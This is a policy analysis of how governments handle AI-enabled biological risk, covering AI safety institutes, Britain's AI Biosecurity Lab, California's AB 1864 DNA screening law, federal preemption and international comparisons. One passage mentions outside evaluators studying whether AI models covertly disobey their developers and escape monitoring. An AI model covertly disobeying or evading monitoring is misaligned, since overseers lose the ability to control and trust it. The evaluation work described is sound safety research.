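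Supporters of compulsory powers argue that a check is not independent if the company can end it. A developer with a worrying model has the most reason to refuse a test, and a voluntary system lets it refuse without penalty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related point that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence it can verify. In the car industry, by contrast, the American road safety agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards.

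Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that companies show more to a partner than to an inspector. They argue that an institute that could block a launch would deal largely with the company's lawyers, who would hand over only what the law required. An institute working as a partner can get an unfinished model, a version without safeguards or a frank conversation with the engineers. De Zoete credits the institute's "trusted relationships" for its ability to test the most important models.

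The record supports this argument. UK AISI has done all its testing without legal power, and some developers have strengthened their safeguards while working with it. OpenAI's agreements with four private evaluators, announced in November 2026, go further. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the project, evaluators can see source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, and talk to the researchers responsible.

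But OpenAI chose those evaluators and the subjects they would study. The work OpenAI describes is about whether models covertly disobey their developers and whether the company's monitoring would detect it, and none of it is about biological weapons. Deep access is much less useful to the public if the company decides what the evaluator studies.

September's dispute also weakens the case for voluntary arrangements, since UK AISI lost access for reasons unrelated to how well it worked with developers. But a British law may not have helped. Such a law would most easily apply to models sold in Britain, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations. A company given conflicting instructions by the British and American governments would probably obey its own. An agreement between the two governments to share their tests, or to let each other run them at the same time, would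 have addressed the problem better.

In the United States, the main weakness has been CAISI's lack of money, stable leadership and freedom to publish. The power to block releases would not fix any of these problems, and it could do harm if the White House used it to favour some companies over others.

The proposed power to compel access is easier to justify now than the power to block a release, because it requires less evidence. A government needs only a good reason to look before it demands access, but it can't defend blocking a release without a standard for what counts as too dangerous, and no government has yet agreed on one for biology. A separate regulator could hold the access power and use it only when cooperation fails, which would let the institute's staff keep working with developers as colleagues.

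The EU will be the first to test compulsory powers at this scale, but it is too early to say whether they will give the AI Office better information or only more paperwork.

### The international network

The institutes also work together in a network launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members adopted its present name, which describes the work more accurately because it refers to measurement, evaluation and science instead of safety.

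The network has no authority over developers or its own members. It appears to have published no joint test of biological risk, and the known joint work on biology is between the British and American institutes. Both countries are members, but membership gave the UK no right to object when the US government asked companies to withhold models from UK AISI.

Britain wants its institute to have a larger international role. Business Standard reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "single set of global principles and standards" at the United Nations in September 2026, and that US President Donald Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". While the two governments disagree this much, the network is more likely to produce shared methods than shared decisions about particular models.

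### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced a second body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money. It is meant to use advanced AI to strengthen defences against biological threats, whether or not AI helped cause them. According to a government description reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will first work on detecting new threats earlier and developing vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster.

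Unlike UK AISI, which tests whether AI models are dangerous, the lab will use AI models to make outbreaks less harmful. It will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, whereas UK AISI is part of a government department. It will work with the national agencies for human health, animal health and defence science. The same package included £65 million for biological surveillance and countermeasures, so the lab adds to conventional public health work instead of replacing it.

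OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, twice the public contribution. None of the support the government describes is cash:

- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models.
- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

Credits let the lab use a company's models for free, so they may cost the company much less than their face value. They also encourage the lab's scientists to build their tools around two suppliers' models, which could be expensive to replace later. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes biological AI models, will also collaborate with the lab.

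The support would be a more serious conflict of interest if the lab's main job were to judge its supporters' models, as UK AISI does. A better system for detecting outbreaks is unlikely to harm these companies. But the lab is also supposed to help the government understand biological threats, including those that AI makes possible, and some of that research could reflect badly on OpenAI's or Anthropic's products. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare rules for drugs designed with AI, a subject in which AI companies have a commercial interest.

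Personal connections could add to the doubts. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*). This gives the government a good reason to be open about the arrangements, though it does not show that anyone acted improperly. The government could publish the agreements with both companies, guarantee the lab's right to publish unwelcome findings, and set aside enough public money for the lab to keep working if a company withdrew its credits.

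## National and subnational governments, and who may regulate what

In the United States, the federal government runs the institute that tests AI models, but the binding rules for the companies that develop them come from California, New York and Illinois. Responsibility for regulating DNA screening has begun to split in a similar way. The federal policy of November 2026 binds people who take federal research money, while a California law signed five weeks earlier binds DNA suppliers whoever their customers are.

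### What each level of government can do

The U.S. Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states and with other countries. Companies sell synthetic DNA and access to AI models across state lines, so Congress could require every DNA supplier to screen its orders and every large AI developer to test for biological risk, but it has not done either.

The president cannot make private companies do these things by executive order alone, because an executive order directs federal agencies, and an agency can bind a company only if Congress has given it the power. Agencies have more freedom to attach conditions to grants, which is why NSTM-6, the new federal screening policy, works through grant conditions. NTI points out that the policy calls for a review at least every four years, so each new administration will have a chance to rewrite it.

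States have a general power to protect health and safety, which they can use even when no grant or interstate sale is involved. A state can regulate a company that makes DNA within its borders, a laboratory that handles pathogens or a developer that offers a model to its residents. Local governments have used this power in biology before. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the federal safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research compulsory for every laboratory in the city, including those without federal grants, which the guidelines did not otherwise bind.

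Federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress can also preempt state law on a whole subject. Even where Congress has not legislated, the dormant Commerce Clause bars states from favouring their own companies over out-of-state ones or burdening interstate trade too heavily.

California's legislators had to consider the rule when they took up AB 1864, the DNA screening bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026), explains that courts generally uphold a state law that treats local and outside sellers alike and serves a legitimate local interest, unless the burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with the benefit. It concludes that the bill seems to meet this test.

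That is the view of the legislature's own staff, and no court has ruled on the question. But the main precedent they cite, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), helps California. In that case the Supreme Court let the state ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pigs. A rule meant to keep dangerous DNA from reaching Californians is more directly connected to their safety than the pork ban was.

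### The dispute over preemption

The effort to stop states from regulating AI began in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models and automated decisions. The bill made exceptions, such as for laws that treat AI no differently from other technology. Supporters argued that companies could not work under fifty sets of rules and that a patchwork would help China catch up. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. If it had survived, California probably could not have enforced SB 53, the AI law it passed later that year.

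President Trump then acted without Congress, using an executive order of 11 December 2025 to direct the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force that would challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome of these laws and make states with them ineligible for some broadband money.

The order does not cancel any state law. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and there is no federal statute on catastrophic AI risk that SB 53 could conflict with. The government could argue that the state laws burden interstate commerce, but the pork ruling makes that argument harder to win.

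In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. The department mainly argued that the law itself treats people unequally. Even winning that argument outright would pose little threat to a law that requires developers to assess whether their models could help someone make a weapon.

A federal statute would be a much greater threat to the state laws. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law that would override state laws imposing undue burdens, and argued that states should not regulate AI development at all. Congress has not passed such a law.

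None of these proposals clearly exempts state laws on catastrophic or biological risk. The December order asked the president's advisers to draft a bill that would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. It allowed for other exemptions but did not name weapons or public safety. The March recommendations would also have kept general state laws, such as those against fraud, but had no exception for catastrophic risk. A state could therefore lose its rules on models that help with biological weapons even if it kept its rules on chatbots for children.

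This choice is defensible because biological weapons are a national security problem and the federal government has the intelligence agencies and the weapons specialists. But that argument holds only if Congress replaces the state rules with a federal one. If Congress preempted SB 53 and its counterparts without a replacement, developers would have no binding duty under US law to assess biological risk.

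The draft Great American AI Act might replace the incident-reporting part of these laws, since California and New York can accept an equivalent federal rule.

Federal preemption of state AI laws would probably not affect DNA screening under California's AB 1864, because the bill regulates companies that make DNA or DNA synthesis machines, not AI. A federal screening statute could displace it, depending on the statute's wording. If the statute set only a minimum standard, California could still require more. If it also barred stricter state rules, suppliers would have the single national standard that many of them want, but no state could respond when the federal rule fell behind the science.

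### How California came to pass AB 1864

The 2026 law was California's third attempt to make screening compulsory. A 2020 bill, AB 1966, would have required the state health department to write screening guidelines and certify suppliers, but it died in an Assembly committee. AB 70, introduced for the next session, would have required suppliers either to join the International Gene Synthesis Consortium or to prove to the department that their own screening was at least as good. LegiScan's *CA AB70* records final votes of 35 to 0 in the Senate and 67 to 0 in the Assembly.

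Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 70 in October 2021. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, he objected that the state would have to charge companies fees before the programme existed. He also questioned whether a "patchwork of state and federal regulations on biosecurity" was the best response to an international problem.

In 2022 the California legislature settled for AB 1963, which required California State University to develop guidance on buying from responsible suppliers and requested that the University of California do the same, according to the latter's *Guidance on Purchasing Gene Synthesis Equipment or Products*. The law was even narrower than the federal funding condition that followed in 2024, since it concerned only purchasing guidance at public universities.

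AB 1864 creates no programme, which avoided Newsom's complaint about fees. It uses the federal government's technical standard and leaves enforcement to the state's Attorney General. Two AI policy groups, Encode AI Corporation and Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it along with groups representing the state's doctors and nurses. The Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition by June 2026.

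Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, as CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) confirms. The text sets no general starting date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California statutes.

### What AB 1864 requires

GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. Suppliers may not make synthetic DNA or RNA in California, or sell or deliver it to customers there, unless they follow the federal screening framework of September 2024. Manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers have the same duty for their machines. Each company must also attest that it complies and post the attestation on a public website.

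The federal framework had let suppliers give their attestations privately to federally funded customers and the agencies that funded them, rather than publish them. Public attestations will help honest buyers find a compliant supplier, and a false one might help the state prove its case. They could also help an attacker identify suppliers that have not made one.

The framework was a guidance document that set out what suppliers "should" do. AB 1864 turns it into law with one sentence, which defines "should" in the framework as a requirement and "encouraged" as a recommendation. Suppliers must therefore screen orders and customers, report suspicious purchases, keep records and protect their information systems. These requirements apply whether or not the buyer has a federal grant, so they cover the drug company and the amateur working at home, who fall outside NSTM-6, if they order from within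 California.

The law places no new duty on ordinary customers, such as a drug company that buys DNA for its research, unless they also sell DNA as suppliers. The framework defines a supplier as one that both makes DNA and distributes it as a service, so the rule does not cover a laboratory that makes DNA only for itself. The safeguard for such a laboratory is the check made when it buys a benchtop machine.

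California delayed the framework's stricter provisions, including the 50-nucleotide minimum and the wider definition of a sequence of concern, from October 2026 to 13 October 2027. From then on, suppliers should also look for short pieces that one customer could combine into something dangerous, whether bought in one order or several over time. This will still miss a customer who splits purchases among several companies.

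### A standard that cannot update itself

The most questionable feature of AB 1864 is that it recognizes only the September 2024 version of the framework. A later federal revision or successor does not change California's requirements unless the legislature amends the law. The law therefore does not require the verified screening software or the new method for identifying sequences of concern that NSTM-6 introduced.

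According to the California Legislature's *AB 1864*, an early analysis, the bill originally would have let suppliers follow equivalent regulations from the state health department if the department chose to write any. Supporters told legislators that the department's power to write regulations would help avoid conflicting requirements and keep up with new threats. The bill's 18 May version already made the 2024 framework the only operative text, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026). The enacted law does not give the department this power.

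Freezing the standard tells suppliers exactly which document they must follow, and it prevents a president who weakens federal screening from weakening California's law at the same time. That risk was realistic, since Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework on the first day of his second term. But screening has to keep up with AI-designed sequences, and amending the law every few years is a poor way to do that. Allowing the state to adopt newer federal standards only if they were at least as strict would have protected against weakening without preventing improvement.

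Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $5,000 for each day a violation continues, depending on the severity of the violation. The version the Judiciary Committee examined in June capped it at $1,000 a day. A supplier that ignored the law for a year could now face about $1.8 million, which could be serious for a small company but less so for a large one. Because the penalty depends on how long the violation lasts and not on the number of orders, a supplier that skipped the check on a single order might owe very little.

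The law does not provide for inspections, audits or test orders. The Attorney General would have to learn of a violation from an employee, a competitor or an outside researcher, and then find experts who could show that the supplier's screening fell short of the framework. It would be easy to identify a company that has posted no attestation, but much harder to catch one that has posted an attestation and runs poor software. NIST's testing under NSTM-6 is meant to catch companies of the second kind.

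### New York's bill

The New York State Assembly's *Bioterrorism Prevention Act* (2025), introduced by Alex Bores, would have required DNA suppliers to follow state health department regulations on dangerous sequences, customer checks and records. In writing them, the department would have had to use generally accepted industry standards and consider the consortium's protocols. Unlike AB 1864, the act would have let the department update its rules without waiting for the legislature.

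The bill's duty for manufacturers applies to laboratory equipment "intended for use by a gene synthesis provider", and the bill defines a provider as a company that makes and distributes DNA. A benchtop machine meant for an ordinary research laboratory may therefore fall outside that duty. The bill also sets no penalty of its own and leaves unclear whether it covers a supplier in another state that ships to New York.

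The bill has not become law. The Assembly passed it on 23 March 2026 and sent it to the Senate's health committee, according to PRIA's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers*. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9279A* (2026) shows that a companion bill reached the Senate's floor calendar, but the Senate does not appear to have voted before the legislature adjourned on 5 June. The companion bill's sponsor, Michael Gianaris, is not running again, according to the *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026) from NYSAFP, the state's association of family physicians. Supporters would probably need to find a new Senate sponsor and reintroduce the bill in 2027.

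### One supplier with customers in California, Texas and abroad

The practical effect of AB 1864 depends on where a supplier makes and sells its DNA. Suppose that in November 2027, when the federal policy and both stages of the California law will be in force, a supplier fills 1,000 orders a month and Texas has no screening law. The figures are invented.

| Orders each month | Federal funding rule alone | California law added, DNA made in Texas | California law added, DNA made in California |
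|---|---|---|---|
| 400 from federally funded laboratories in both states | Screening required | Screening required | Screening required |
| 200 from privately funded customers in California | No duty | Screening required | Screening required |
| 250 from privately funded customers in Texas | No duty | No duty | Screening required |
| 150 from privately funded customers abroad | No duty | No duty | Screening required |
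| Total that the supplier must screen | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

If the supplier operates only in Texas, California's law raises the share of orders it has to screen from 40% to 60%. If its factory is in California, it has to screen every order, because the law covers all DNA made in the state, wherever the customer is. California can therefore protect people in other states and countries by regulating its own manufacturers.

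A supplier that has to screen 600 orders may choose to screen the other 400 too, since running two systems would cost money and risk mistakes. But it could also stop selling to private customers in California and lose a fifth of its orders, or move a California factory to Texas and avoid the duty to screen orders from customers outside California. The state law would not affect a company with no factory, private customers or funded customers in California.

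AB 1864 applies to foreign companies that deliver to customers in California, but the state's Attorney General may have no practical way to collect penalties from them, and the federal government controls the border. Foreign suppliers would have a stronger reason to obey a federal statute, because breaking it could lose them a much larger market. According to the opinion article in the Washington Examiner, even Chinese companies that want American customers would comply. Hopkins lists jurisdictional limits and congressional gridlock among the obstacles.

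### Have the states been faster?

Supporters of state action say that states can act while Congress is stuck. AB 1864 had its first committee hearing on 24 March 2026 and became law about six months later. During that time, the federal government still had not replaced its 2024 framework, and neither federal screening bill passed. Three states have also passed laws on AI developers, while Congress has passed none.

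But California took six years from its first screening bill, and New York's Assembly had an earlier version of its bill in the 2023–2024 session. State bills also face vetoes, deadlines and full legislative calendars. It is useful to have many states that could act first, but any particular state may be slow.

States can also try different rules and learn from the results. Illinois's compulsory audits are one such experiment, but other states have mostly copied one another, and AB 1864 copies a federal document. Learning also requires someone to measure the results. California could place harmless test orders with suppliers before and after January 2027 and count how many they flag, but the law neither requires nor funds such a test.

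A third argument is that state laws push Congress to act, because companies would prefer one federal rule to many state ones. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, gives California credit for acting but wants a single federal standard, warning that a patchwork of state laws would be "difficult to administer and easy to route around". But he and several other suppliers were already calling for a federal law before California passed AB 1864, so the state law did not create that demand, though it may strengthen their case.

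### Uneven coverage, avoidance and duplicated work

The objection that state laws are easy to avoid is stronger for DNA than for AI developers. California's DNA law does not stop an attacker from receiving an unscreened order in another state, and an outbreak that began there could spread to California. To avoid SB 53, an AI company would have to give up its customers in California as well as move its offices, and few large developers would do that. Models also have users in every state, so a safeguard that a developer adds to satisfy California or New York will usually protect people elsewhere.

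Open-weight models are an exception, since California cannot control copies that people have downloaded in other states. A national statute would not give anyone control of those copies either, so this is not a reason to prefer federal law.

Duplicate compliance work has so far been a smaller problem than critics predicted. The three state laws on AI developers share much of their wording, and a developer that meets the shorter deadline for incident reports in New York and Illinois will usually meet California's too. Compliance costs could grow if New York's new office adds its own regulations or other states require different audits.

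The overlap is more awkward for DNA suppliers. A supplier that obtains federal certification under NSTM-6 will already have stronger screening than California requires, yet it must still compare its practices with the 2024 framework, which the federal government has replaced, and attest to following it. Most of the federal and state duties are consistent, so the extra cost should be modest. The legislature could remove most of this cost by accepting federal certification as proof of compliance.

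Finally, state governments know less about biological weapons than the federal government does. A state official who received a developer's risk assessment would rarely have the security clearance or the laboratory needed to check it, and no American state appears to have a counterpart to CAISI. The state laws partly avoid this problem by requiring companies to disclose information instead of requiring officials to make technical judgments. AB 1864 avoids it by using a standard that federal specialists had already written.

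Testing for dangerous capabilities can require classified knowledge, which is a good reason for states to leave it to national bodies. This is a much weaker reason for states not to require DNA screening, because checking whether a company keeps records or verifies its customers needs no such knowledge. States already inspect restaurants and license doctors, and a suitable inspector could learn to make these checks.

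### How other countries divide the work

The European Union is more centralised than the United States for general-purpose AI models and less so for national security. The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on those models and can fine their developers, so a developer does not face 27 national regulators on biological risk. But the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. National ministries therefore hold much of Europe's secret knowledge about biological weapons. The Commission's AI Office may need their help to assess a model, but it cannot force them to share what they know.

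In the United Kingdom, Westminster is responsible for national security, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own public health services. Preventing an attack is therefore mainly a task for the UK government, but much of the response to an outbreak is devolved. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 lets the UK government impose security measures on laboratories anywhere in the country that hold listed pathogens. Parliament could probably also make DNA screening compulsory across the whole country as a security measure. The practical difficulty would be getting a supplier's warning to the right health authority.

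China's central government can override local rules, so a dispute over preemption would differ from one in the United States. The national Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, covers pathogens, laboratories and biotechnology. Local legislatures can add rules that do not contradict national law, and in 2022 Shenzhen and Shanghai both used this power to pass AI regulations intended mainly to develop local industry. A city could try out a safety measure that Beijing later adopted, but it could not keep a stricter rule if Beijing objected.

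Canada used to have a gap like the one NSTM-6 leaves. Federal rules covered people who imported human pathogens but not those who obtained them inside the country. The Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009 closed that gap by requiring a licence for most work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, whatever their origin and whoever pays for the work. Parliament relied on its power over criminal law, which applies in every province, even though the provinces run most of the health system. The act mainly covers people who handle pathogens, so it is closer to the American rules on listed agents than to a law on DNA orders. But it shows that a federal country can regulate private laboratories without funding conditions.

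Australia's approach is the most useful model for American states if Congress does not act. Australia's federal parliament has no general power over biotechnology, and a federal law alone might not have covered some individuals, universities and state bodies. The Gene Technology Act 2000 therefore created one national regulator for work with genetically modified organisms, and the states passed matching laws to cover what the federal law could not. The federal and state governments supervise the scheme together and must agree on large changes, so those changes are slow.

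American states could similarly copy AB 1864, since its standard is a public document that any legislature can adopt. If enough states with large biotechnology industries did so, suppliers would have fewer places where they could avoid screening. But because the standard is fixed, each state that copied it would have to amend its own law whenever the science changed. Australia avoids much of that problem by having a single regulator.

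## How countries compare, and what falls between them

Several works from 2026 compare countries' rules on AI-enabled biological risk. Each covers only part of the subject, and most count written rules without measuring whether anyone follows them.

### What the comparisons cover

DNA screening has received the most attention. Hopkins compares the United States with the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, using published laws, bills and guidance. Hopkins counts three American federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 since 2022. The 18 include letters, strategies and bills that Congress never passed, so the increase reflects growing interest more than it does regulation.

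Hopkins attributes the international pattern to market size and informal contacts between officials. On this account, New Zealand acted despite its small market because its officials belong to the right network, while China and India have no screening policy despite their large markets because their ties to Washington are weaker. The hypothesis is reasonable but rests on a handful of cases, and New Zealand's bill has not become law. The article appeared on 8 October 2026 but describes the situation in spring, so it treats the new American policy as still to come. NSTM-6 followed four weeks later.

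Zakaria and colleagues cover more of the world, using policy documents and international standards to sort jurisdictions into adopters, partial adopters and non-adopters. They class the United States as an adopter, along with the EU and New Zealand, which have only proposed making screening compulsory. They class the United Kingdom as a partial adopter, although it has already published its guidance. The labels therefore describe what governments plan better than what suppliers must do today.

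The closest thing to a global tracker is the DNA Synthesis Map, which covers suppliers rather than laws and is kept by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva. According to Zakaria and colleagues, it lists more than 700 suppliers, and an outsider can identify a screening system at only 69 of them (under 10%). The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports a higher figure from the industry itself, measured by market share. In 2017 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium estimated that it covered about 80% of the global commercial market.

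Both figures could be right. A few large companies sell much of the world's synthetic DNA, whereas the map counts every supplier equally, regardless of size. It also misses any company that screens without advertising it. Neither figure measures how well the screening works.

For biological AI models, the closest equivalent is the policy dashboard by Manlangit and colleagues. They linked 103 of the 361 protein engineering models in an Epoch AI dataset to a country through the main author's institution; 42 were American and 11 British. They then checked whether each of 14 American and four British policies was binding and whether it applied to a model's output, and found that none created an enforceable duty before anyone made physical material.

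The dashboard's count of models leaves out some of the best known, because the dataset classed ESM-2 and ESM-3 as general-purpose and lacked ProteinMPNN. This hardly affects the legal finding, which depends on the policies. The omission of China, Singapore and the EU's member states, all left for future work, is more serious.

*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, the July 2026 report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, does include China. Alongside its experiments, it has a short narrative section, with no scoring, on the EU, the United States and China. The section gives China the most space and describes a Chinese system of five layers, from legal prohibitions to ethics committees. It does not mention that China has no national rule on DNA screening, although elsewhere the report supports making screening mandatory.

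China appears to be behind in Hopkins but ahead in the Shanghai report because the two works cover different areas. Hopkins focuses on DNA suppliers, while most of the Chinese rules apply to laboratories and research ethics.

### A test of what suppliers do

Zakaria and colleagues cite one study that tested what suppliers do in practice. Researchers placed test orders for sensitive material with 38 suppliers in the name of a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory, and 36 shipped it. Membership of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium made almost no difference, since 12 of the 13 members shipped the material, as did 24 of the 25 other suppliers.

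The study tested one kind of order, so it does not give a failure rate for all dangerous orders. It does show that counting laws or memberships can reveal little, because such a count would have rated the consortium's members well above the rest. Comparing countries would require similar tests in each of them, repeated as the rules change. NIST's planned tests under NSTM-6 could cover suppliers that seek American certification, but nobody has a comparable programme for other suppliers.

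### Screening rules outside the United States

The United Kingdom published its screening guidance on 8 October 2024. It addresses both suppliers and their customers, and covers checks on sequences and buyers, the handling of suspicious orders, and benchtop synthesisers. Hopkins likens it to the US health department's 2023 guidance, but notes that it isn't backed by anything comparable to the American funding condition. In June 2026 Zakaria and colleagues still described compliance as voluntary. The government could strengthen the guidance without a new statute by making compliance a condition of public research grants, as the United States did in 2024.

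The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen orders, whoever the customer is. Suppliers would have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop synthesisers would need built-in screening. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue.

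As written, this is stronger than NSTM-6, which relies mainly on buyers' fear of losing grants. But it is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments may change it before they agree on a text, which Hopkins expects in 2027. Enforcement would also be left to member states, so if one country audited its suppliers less strictly than the others, companies that wanted to avoid the cost of screening would have a reason to move there.

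New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening compulsory. It would give a regulator the power to approve and oversee suppliers, and make non-compliance an offence. The bill stalled because it also contains controversial provisions on genetically modified organisms, and by March 2026 talks within the governing coalition had failed to revive it. A separate screening bill might have fared better, since screening was not the main obstacle.

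China has no national screening rule or guidance. Two of its large suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and attest that they screen. This helps because many customers use the largest companies, but the test order results are a reason not to treat an attestation as proof.

### Four jurisdictions at four points

The table shows the strongest rule at each point as of November 2026. "None" means no rule or guidance deals specifically with biological risk at that point, even if a general law might apply.

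| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Binding in California (SB 53, in force January 2026), with New York and Illinois to follow; no federal duty (White House accord, voluntary, September 2026) | Binding (AI Act, enforceable since August 2026) | None (government's *Artificial intelligence update*, September 2026) | Guidance (AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025) |
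| Biological AI model | None (Manlangit and colleagues, April 2026) | None for most models (Mayer Brown on the Commission's guidelines, July 2026) | None (Manlangit and colleagues, April 2026) | Guidance (*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, July 2026) |
| DNA supplier | Funding condition (NSTM-6, November 2026); binding in California from January 2027 (AB 1864, September 2026) | None yet; binding rule proposed (Hopkins, on the proposal of December 2025) | Guidance (Hopkins, on the guidance of October 2024) | None (Hopkins, as of spring 2026) |
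| Laboratory | Funding condition (policy on high-risk research, July 2026); binding for listed agents (Federal Select Agent Program rules, in force November 2026) | Binding on containment (Directive 2009/41/EC, 2009) | Binding for listed pathogens (Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act, 2001) | Binding (Biosecurity Law, 2021) |

Laboratories are the only area where all four jurisdictions have binding rules. Governments have regulated laboratories for decades, mostly to prevent accidents and theft, and those laws apply whether or not AI was involved. The laws differ in purpose. The EU directive concerns the safe containment of genetically modified micro-organisms, while the British act aims to keep dangerous pathogens away from terrorists.

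China's Biosecurity Law is among the broadest of its kind. According to the Shanghai report, the law requires biotechnology projects to be classified by risk, bars individuals from possessing controlled biological equipment, and allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Separate regulations set four levels of laboratory containment, and measures from 2023 and 2026 require institutional ethics committees to review certain research, including some work on AI.

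No jurisdiction has a binding rule specifically for biological AI models. China's guidance comes closest, because it places AI applications that design pathogens in one of the top two of its five risk tiers. The British government also recognised the danger in its 2023 biological security strategy and a 2025 progress report, but these set out aims and contain no instructions for developers.

The entries for DNA suppliers will probably change first. If the EU adopts its Biotech Act and Congress passes one of the screening bills, two of the largest markets will have binding rules for all suppliers by the end of the decade.

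### Suppliers in other countries

A country can have good rules at all four points and still be exposed to weak rules in other countries. In a one-page brief, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) says that many suppliers outside the United States save money by not screening. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, because everyone's protection depends on the least careful supplier an attacker can find.

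They argue that the differences between countries will tend to grow. Suppliers in countries with rules gain experience, better software and trained staff, and standards then rise to match what those suppliers can do. Small companies elsewhere face a growing list of requirements. Researchers IBBIS interviewed across 15 African countries said their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules. Zakaria and colleagues found little sign of opposition to screening there.

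They propose that suppliers adopt screening in stages. A new supplier might begin by comparing orders with a recognised list, confirming that each customer has an institutional email address and a plausible delivery address, and naming one employee to handle suspicious orders. Outside testing and screening by function would come later. They worry that if governments make the most advanced practices a condition of entry, suppliers that cannot meet them will give up altogether.

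A large exporter can afford to meet the standards in NSTM-6, but a small supplier with local customers has little reason to try. Easier first steps would bring in more of these small suppliers, though a step such as an email check would do little to stop a capable attacker. Easier first steps and full standards can coexist if governments say plainly that a supplier that has taken only the first step is not yet safe to rely on.

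A public list of which suppliers screen would conflict with Monrad and colleagues' aim of keeping attackers guessing, but honest buyers need to know which suppliers are responsible. A confidential register that governments and research institutions could consult would serve most buyers without publicly revealing which suppliers don't screen.

### Models that anyone can download

Governments can at least locate an unscreened supplier, but an open-weight model has no single location once people have copied it. The government of the country where it was developed can act only before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says that open-weight models are quickly catching up with closed ones. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that no single intervention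 can close the gaps that such models help to create.

The number of countries involved makes a common rule harder. The study behind the Global Risk Index, cited by Chan and colleagues, found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Of the 57 advanced tools the study examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source part. The study found no correlation between a tool's usefulness for misuse and how easily people could get it, which suggests that developers have not restricted access to riskier tools more than to others.

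Suppose a university in one country publishes a biological AI model, a website in a second country hosts the files, and a scientist in a third downloads them and orders DNA from a supplier in a fourth. The first country could have required a test before publication. The second could tell the website to remove the files, but other copies would remain. The third has authority over the scientist but may not know she is using the model. The fourth can require the supplier to screen orders. Each government might reasonably think another is mainly responsible, and if the first and fourth have no rules, strict laws in the other two will achieve little.

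The EU applies the AI Act to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in its market, wherever the company is based. This gives foreign developers a reason to test their models before release. The rule works less well when a developer does not want European customers, because people in Europe can still obtain a copy of the model.

China and the United States would have the greatest effect if they acted together, because most of the leading developers are based there. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that both have an interest in cooperating, because an outbreak started with the help of either country's models could harm both. The Shanghai report offers some evidence that researchers in China see the danger the same way. It says that unrestricted access to a model's parameters severely limits what anyone can do after release,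 and calls for release rules to keep pace with capability.

But the two governments also compete over AI, and open-weight models help Chinese developers win users abroad. Both governments have an interest in preventing outbreaks, but that does not determine which would give up an advantage first. A narrow agreement on which biological tests to run before publishing a model would constrain both sides less than a limit on publication.

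### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is nearly universal, and its ban already covers agents designed with AI. The ban applies to biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". The convention deliberately has no list of agents, although the Shanghai report groups it with older frameworks that focus on states and lists of known pathogens.

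The report is more accurate about states. The convention is an agreement between governments and requires each of them to prevent biological weapons within its territory, but it does not specify how. A country with no rule on DNA screening, or none on AI models, is therefore not obviously breaking it.

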